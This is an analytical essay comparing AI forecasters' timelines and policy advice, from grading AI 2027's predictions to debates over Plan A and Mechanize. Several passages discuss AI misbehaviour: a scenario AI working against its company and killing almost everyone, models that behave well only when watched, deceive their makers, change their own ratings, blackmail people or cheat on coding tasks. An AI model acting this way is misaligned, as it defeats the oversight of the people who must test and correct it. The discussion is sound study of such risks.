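The AI 2027 authors grade their scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A score of 100% means that a measure has moved as fast as in the story, and 50% means half as fast. At a pace of 75%, the 16 months from April 2025 to August 2026 would cover 12 months of the story.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging individual predictions, which they judged a worse method, gave 75%. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

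The rise from 65% is a little hard to interpret because the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation and changed how they estimated others. They are also scoring their own predictions, but they have published the measures, and an outsider who weighted them differently would still find it hard to conclude that the scenario's predictions about speed had failed.

Among the predictions about particular events, the one for early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", did best. The authors were also about right that China's best models would be six months behind, since a combined index of capabilities put the gap at about seven months. The prediction for mid-2026 did badly. The authors predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make acquiring compute a high priority, and they think they would have heard if this had happened. They also doubt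 that the leading American companies are as secure as the story assumed, because current AI agents could probably get past their defences.

They say their biggest error was in forecasting public attention. The survey they had chosen showed no increase in concern, though they suspect it was a poor measure. Other forecasters made a similar mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The respondents' median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

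When the authors graded the scenario in August, the measure furthest behind it was the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In their November forecast, they put a closely related measure five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have jumped, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can yet measure it well.

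### How Erdil has scored

Erdil did not write a month-by-month scenario, so there is less to grade. The table sets his main expectations from spring 2025 beside events.

| Expectation | What has happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI could book a flight by the end of 2025 | The best agent completed 73% of simple computer tasks on a standard test, about as many as people do | Probably right |
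| Revenue per AI chip would stay roughly constant | It did in 2025, then rose at OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly right |
| Nvidia's growth would slow with each doubling | Growth rose to 103% a year | Wrong so far |
| AI revenue would stop doubling every year before 2033 | It has more than doubled each year | Too early to tell |
| AI software would not speed up much until AI had automated much of the economy | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, by METR's estimate | Wrong if AI is the main cause |

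Erdil's predictions have been most accurate about what AI could not yet do and least accurate about money. This is a problem for his forecast because it relies on revenue.

Benchmarks distinguish much less between the two sides. In the survey Epoch AI described, the median forecasts for 2025 were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and off by 7 to 20 percentage points on the other three. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker guide to real work than Lifland does, so he can accept fast progress on them. Revenue is a fairer test. The surveyed forecasters predicted only about half of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning by the end of 2025, even though most of them expected rapid progress.

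### Has the gap narrowed?

In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians were 36 years apart. By January 2026 the gap had shrunk to about 14 years, if Erdil's date was still 2045. Of that 22-year reduction, 18 years came from Erdil's revisions and four from Kokotajlo's.

In 2023, Erdil expected to wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo. By January 2026, that ratio had fallen to about four. Kokotajlo now expects to wait about two years, assuming TED-AI arrives a year after a Superhuman AI Researcher built in late 2027. Erdil's forecast of 2045 is 18 years away, so the ratio would be back to about nine. His view has probably changed since he made that forecast, and repeating his revenue calculation with the latest data gives about 2040, but that closes only a small part of the gap.

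The two camps' forecasts overlapped for a few months. In November 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, the same year Edelman had given two months earlier, while Sevilla's was close to Erdil's. At that point, forecasters at Epoch disagreed with each other as much as they did with Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* authors. The events of 2026 have moved the *AI 2027* authors' forecasts away from the other camp's again, without settling how well AI handles ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between tidy tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

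### Careful updating, or following the news?

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have also changed direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of well-known forecasters. Most moved their medians earlier between 2023 and early 2025, although Besiroglu was an exception. During the rest of 2025, several moved theirs later and only one moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

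FutureSearch treats this as a warning. Someone who can predict that next month's news will shorten their forecast already has a reason to shorten it today. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and long runs in one direction are suspicious. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row from February 2025, then earlier three times. If each move were equally likely to go either way, seven moves would change direction at most once about 11% of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence of a bias.

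Some of the moves in 2025 were also to be expected, because each month without AGI rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median later. For example, if a forecaster gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive during 2025 and it didn't, their new median would be the date by which they had previously given AGI a 55% chance of arriving.

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo changed his forecast after talking to Greenblatt, and he relies partly on Greenblatt and Lifland to estimate how fast coding uplift is growing. When all three shorten their forecasts in the same season, those changes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

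Frequent revisions have an advantage because the forecasters give numerical reasons that later data can test. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's November measurement of the doubling time was 3.6 months, so their revision was in the right direction but slightly too small. Kokotajlo's decision to lower the bar for the Automated Coder is much harder to test, and so is a revision based mainly on METR's estimate of one company's progress.

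Erdil has revised his forecast less often, but he has twice moved his date much earlier. In March 2025, Barnett asked him why he did not expect more surprises in the same direction. Within about a month, Erdil's median had moved another ten years earlier.

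## Why do the two sides give opposite advice on slowing AI?

The AI Futures Project wants governments to hold superintelligence back until 2040. The Mechanize founders want the whole economy automated as soon as possible. They disagree partly because only the AI Futures Project expects dangerous systems within a few years. But their advice also depends on their beliefs about safety, politics and the value of human control, which could stay the same even if their forecasts changed.

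### What each side proposes

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split when the leading company finds signs that its best AI is working against it. In one, the company carries on, and the AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, the company goes back to an older model, builds successors whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence a few months later than it otherwise would have. *AI 2027* presents this slowdown as a way things might turn out well, but does not recommend it.

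In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended "Plan A", which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate advanced AI together, so each can check its own systems without fearing that the other is racing ahead.

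At home, the government would restrict what companies can do with very large computing clusters and require them to publish their research ideas. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes the central idea as replacing AI companies' voluntary promises with a treaty on computing power.

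In the AI 2027 authors' economic model, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. At the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu usually discuss, output would grow only 14-fold in a decade. So the AI 2027 authors, who want to slow AI, expect more growth under their restrictions than Erdil and Besiroglu, who want to speed it up, usually predict without any.

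Besiroglu told the New York Times that Mechanize wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. The founders gave their reasons in two essays. *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025) argued that full automation is coming whatever anyone does, and that its benefits will probably far outweigh its downsides. About a month later, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) answered the fear that superintelligence will kill everyone. The essay was a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are much more pessimistic than the *AI 2027* authors, so some of its arguments do not apply to Plan A.

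### Would there be time to fix mistakes?

The Mechanize founders expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, with people building one version after another and correcting the faults they find. They think this will work because they expect a long middle stage between powerless systems and systems that could take over the world. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down against its will but which could not conquer the world. Such AI might sometimes resist control, but people could still notice and correct its faults.

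The argument depends on how long the middle stage lasts. Suppose a company needs six months to notice a fault, find its cause and train a successor that doesn't have it. A ten-year middle stage would allow 20 rounds of correction, and a one-year stage would allow two. *AI 2027* puts about half a year between human-level AI and superintelligence, which leaves time for about one round.

AI systems could shorten each round by doing much of the safety work. But the company would then rely on systems it does not yet trust to judge whether their successors are safe. Some faults also take time to appear in ordinary use, however fast the AI systems work.

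Critics of the essay on LessWrong raised a different objection, which would apply even to a slow takeoff. They argued that fixing weak systems does not show that the first system able to take control will be safe. An AI might behave well unless it is certain that nobody is testing it and that a rebellion would succeed. Earlier corrections would have removed only the faults that people could see. The AI would pass every test, and the company might then trust it to design its successors.

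Barnett and colleagues reply that anybody's good behaviour could hide a plot. A co-worker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is a good reason not to assume that present models are secretly hostile, but a much weaker reason to give an untested system control of things that people could not take back, because being wrong would do much more harm than in an office.

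A slow takeoff would still help with hidden faults. An AI barely able to deceive its makers would probably do it badly at first, and people could catch it while it was too weak to do lasting harm. If that ability arrived suddenly, they might get no warning. The founders' case for iteration therefore depends on dangerous abilities developing gradually, as well as on a slow takeoff.

### How hard is alignment?

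Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but also made them like ice cream. They conclude that nobody can predict what goals a trained AI will have.

The Mechanize founders think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Companies train AI by gradient descent, which directly adjusts all the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The founders think this is closer to how a person learns. For example, a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

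But direct control over those numbers does not determine which goal the training produces. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on ratings. Its goal might be to help customers, or it might be to get high ratings. Either goal would produce the same behavior until the model found an easier way to get high ratings than helping customers, such as changing the ratings itself. Better training data could rule out some unwanted goals, but only those somebody had thought to test for.

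The founders also looked at six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien motives, including models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They point out that this misbehaviour is rare and recognisably human. One reader of their essay was not reassured, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Another reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence in present models does not rule it out. The founders object that a theory which makes no predictions about present systems cannot be tested. They are right that such a theory deserves less confidence. Still, if a system is too weak to carry out a deception, we learn little about its successors from the fact that it has never done so.

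The two sides are closer on this than the essay suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that companies will not have that time on their present course. To rebut him, the founders would have to show that companies will solve the problem without slowing down. Their best evidence is that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them. That is real progress, but checking whether a model follows instructions is easier than finding out what goals it has.

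### Can anyone slow a technology down?

The Mechanize founders think physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people invent, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They note that when the Aztecs and the Spanish met, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies, even though they had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

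Luke Drago, who co-founded a startup that builds AI to help workers compete with automation, answered them in *Technocalvinism*. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. Governments also paid for solar and wind power long before these sources could compete with coal, and so changed which technology won.

The founders had partly anticipated the second example. They accept that societies can restrict a technology when something else does the job nearly as well, which is how they explain the heavy regulation of nuclear power. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, as nuclear weapons did. Drago complains that this makes the theory impossible to refute, much as the founders complain about Yudkowsky and Soares, because the founders can say that any technology people gave up was not important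 enough.

Even if the founders are right about this, Plan A could work. They say that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not give it up permanently, and Plan A requires only a delay. They respond to the counterexample of human cloning by saying it has been possible for only about one generation, too short a time to show that people will never do it. But a generation is more than twice as long as the delay in Plan A. The founders could fairly reply that cloning offers no quick advantage, so countries have had little reason to go ahead while others held back.

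Even if automation is inevitable, that is also no reason to speed it up. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, believes that technology largely determines history and worries about AI for that reason. Citizens won't necessarily live well once governments stop needing their work. If Mechanize can make automation arrive sooner, other people can presumably delay it. If Mechanize makes no difference because others would do the same work, it can take little credit for the benefits.

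How well a treaty could work depends partly on the dispute about computing power. If better AI requires ever more chips, as Erdil believes, governments can slow progress by watching a few chip manufacturers and large data centres. If AI can improve rapidly on existing chips, as *AI 2027* warns, a country could break the treaty using computers it already has. Slowing AI is therefore more practical if Erdil is right, and more urgent but harder if *AI 2027* is. Plan A tries to address this by also slowing research on algorithms. One reader still expected someone to find a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn, which would make limits on chips much less useful.

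Politics may be a bigger obstacle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it assumed that American leaders would adopt the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, including its focus on the race with China. The reader doubted they would, and thought that a government that did hold that view would simply take over the AI companies. On Astral Codex Ten, another reader called Plan A a wish-list and asked who could possibly put such a deal together. Because the AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, these objections are not evidence of bad forecasting, but they do show that the plan could be good advice and still have little chance of being followed.

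### What would ten years of delay cost?

In their launch statement, Barnett and colleagues promised much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. If AI would also cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Sevilla of Epoch AI, speaking only for himself, supports faster development partly because getting the benefits in 10 years rather than 20 could matter a great deal to his older relatives.

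About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented every death from 2030 onwards, a ten-year delay would lead to roughly 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of more than 0.75 points would be enough.

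The calculation makes two simplifications that favour the Mechanize founders. It leaves out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for delay, and it assumes AI would bring no medical progress during the ten years, even though Plan A allows enough AI for the economy to grow 200-fold.

Sevilla has said that he would not wait 100 years to reduce the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, although he does not think anyone faces that choice. By the same arithmetic, this is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because nearly all of them would die during the wait. But the same reduction of 14 percentage points would be almost twice what is needed to justify a ten-year delay. Someone could therefore share his priorities and still support Plan A, if they thought it would make AI that much safer.

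Erdil's later date for automation also gives him a reason to want faster progress, whether or not it makes him feel safer. If automation is coming around 2030 anyway, bringing it forward by a year helps relatively few people. If it is coming in 2045, many people now in their sixties will not live to see it, and bringing it forward by ten years could matter enormously to them.

### Would it be bad for AI to hold power?

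Based on the founders' podcast interview, Zvi thought Besiroglu and Erdil were happy to give AI control of almost all real resources, and of the future. *AI 2027*, by contrast, treats losing control to AI as one of the worst things that could happen.

The founders' written argument is more careful. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and the founders argue that the two should therefore also accept superintelligent AI, provided it is morally similar to humans. But many people would object to being ruled by a small group of superintelligent humans, even ones with ordinary morals. It is consistent to welcome more intelligent beings and still want a say in what they do.

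The two sides disagree partly about values, which no forecast can settle. Even if AI ran the world well and people were rich and safe, people would disagree about whether humanity had lost something important. There is also a factual question about whether people would stay rich and safe, and two of the founders' arguments on this are hard to reconcile.

Mechanize's *Life after work* compares humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 and receive a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In the comparison, trillions of AI systems take the place of the migrants. But Qatar's citizens live well because the state belongs to them and the migrants have no power over it. If AI held most of the power, people would have to rely on it to respect their property. One critic argued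 that AI would have less reason to do so once human labour was worthless, because it could then gain more by taking people's land and capital than by trading with them.

### Who would gain?

Barnett's published wage forecasts are unusually grim for someone who sells automation. Drago quotes his estimates from earlier in 2025, which give a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive, and a two-in-three chance that this will happen within 100 years. Barnett argues that the number of AI workers could grow quickly while the supply of land and energy could not. Each extra worker would then add less output, and wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

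The founders expect people to live on investments, government payments and charity instead. They argue that rich countries already tax high earners heavily and spend more on welfare than on almost anything else, and that the rich would have stopped this if they could. Drago replies that oil states better show how governments behave when they do not need their people's work, and that many oil states treat their people much worse than Qatar does. Barnett himself has written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, in which case AI could leave them worse off.

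One of Mechanize's own investors is also doubtful. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow indefinitely. In the past, adding machines and buildings made workers relatively scarcer, which raised wages and stopped the owners' share of income from continually growing. If machines can do all the work, this effect disappears. They add that much of the new wealth is in private companies whose shares ordinary savers cannot buy, and they see no obvious solution.

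Plan A also depends on redistribution. It predicts that the average person will become about 200 times richer, but only because governments pay a citizens' dividend. The main difference is timing. Plan A would give governments years to set up these payments before superintelligence arrived, while most people might still have some bargaining power. The founders trust existing institutions to keep redistributing after that power has gone.

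### Profit and alarm

Drago suspects the essay on inevitability is a recruiting tool. Few engineers are good enough to advance AI, and those with doubts may be easier to hire if they believe someone else will do the work anyway. Mechanize also gains directly when AI companies spend more on training environments. Drago has a commercial interest too, since his startup sells the alternative.

The founders' defenders point out that all three doubted the standard arguments about AI risk long before they started the company, which makes it less likely that they adopted their views for profit. Barnett's wage forecasts also suggest this, since someone trying to make automation popular would be unlikely to publish them. The founders' financial interest is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not make any of them wrong.

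The *AI 2027* authors face the opposite charge. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismiss their work as the product of "doomers", who think superintelligence is bound to destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people need to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. The growth figures in Plan A support his claim that the group does not oppose growth.

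The charge of alarmism covers two separate claims. Events have run somewhat behind *AI 2027*, so it exaggerated the speed of AI progress, but not wildly. Its good record on speed is not evidence for or against the other claim, that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its authors also run a nonprofit that depends on donors who worry about AI, so their motives can be suspected too.

### How much do the forecasts explain?

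Erdil puts the chance of full automation within ten years at 30%. A commenter on his essay put it at 65% to 70% but thought the two estimates called for similar actions. The commenter has a point, because even a 30% chance justifies serious preparation. The commenter thought the chance of AGI within three years, which they put at 25% to 30%, mattered more, and that the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment mattered more still.

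Another commenter replied that the difference between a median of 5 years and one of 20 matters for politics and for safety research. The United States would hold one presidential election in 5 years and five in 20. A research programme of five three-year steps, each building on the last, takes 15 years however many people work on it, so it would be worth starting if the median were 20 years but nearly pointless if it were 5.

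Both commenters were discussing what to do about a danger. Erdil himself gave the 30% figure, in the same month that he helped launch a company to make automation happen sooner. People can use a forecast to judge how urgently to act, but they need other beliefs to decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down. The table shows how much each of those beliefs depends on when automation comes and how quickly it happens.

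| Belief | Effect of a later date | Effect of a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| People can find and fix faults in time | Small, if takeoff is still sudden | Large, because there are more rounds of correction |
| Alignment is easy | None on the difficulty, but there are more years to work on it | Dangerous behaviour is more likely to appear in weak systems first |
| Governments can slow AI | More time to negotiate | Easier to enforce, if progress is slow because it needs more chips |
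| Delay costs many lives | A stronger reason to speed up, for people who are already old | Small |
| AI could acceptably hold power | None | None |
| Most people will gain from automation | Small | More time to set up payments before wages fall |

The history of the forecasts is a partial test of whether different timelines explain the opposite advice. Erdil moved his date much earlier and still became a founder of Mechanize. Barnett expected rapid economic growth far sooner than Erdil did, but signed the same launch statement. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time on Plan A in the year before July 2026. The two sides' forecasts briefly overlapped during that year, but their advice remained just as far apart.

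These are only a few people, and they may have been slow to change their minds in public. But Zvi, who disagrees with the founders about almost everything, reached a similar conclusion from their interview. He thought the late dates they predict, their confidence that the problems would be easy, and their lack of concern about outcomes he finds terrible were more than enough to explain why they started Mechanize.

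The forecasts matter more to the AI Futures Project's advice than to Mechanize's. If Kokotajlo came to expect a gradual takeoff in the 2040s, he would have much less reason to want an emergency treaty now, since he already thinks that alignment is solvable with enough time. The Mechanize founders would lose their argument that people can correct AI as they go if they came to expect a sudden takeoff in 2028. But they would still want automation sooner if they kept believing that alignment is easy, that AI would make acceptable rulers and that every year of delay means more deaths.
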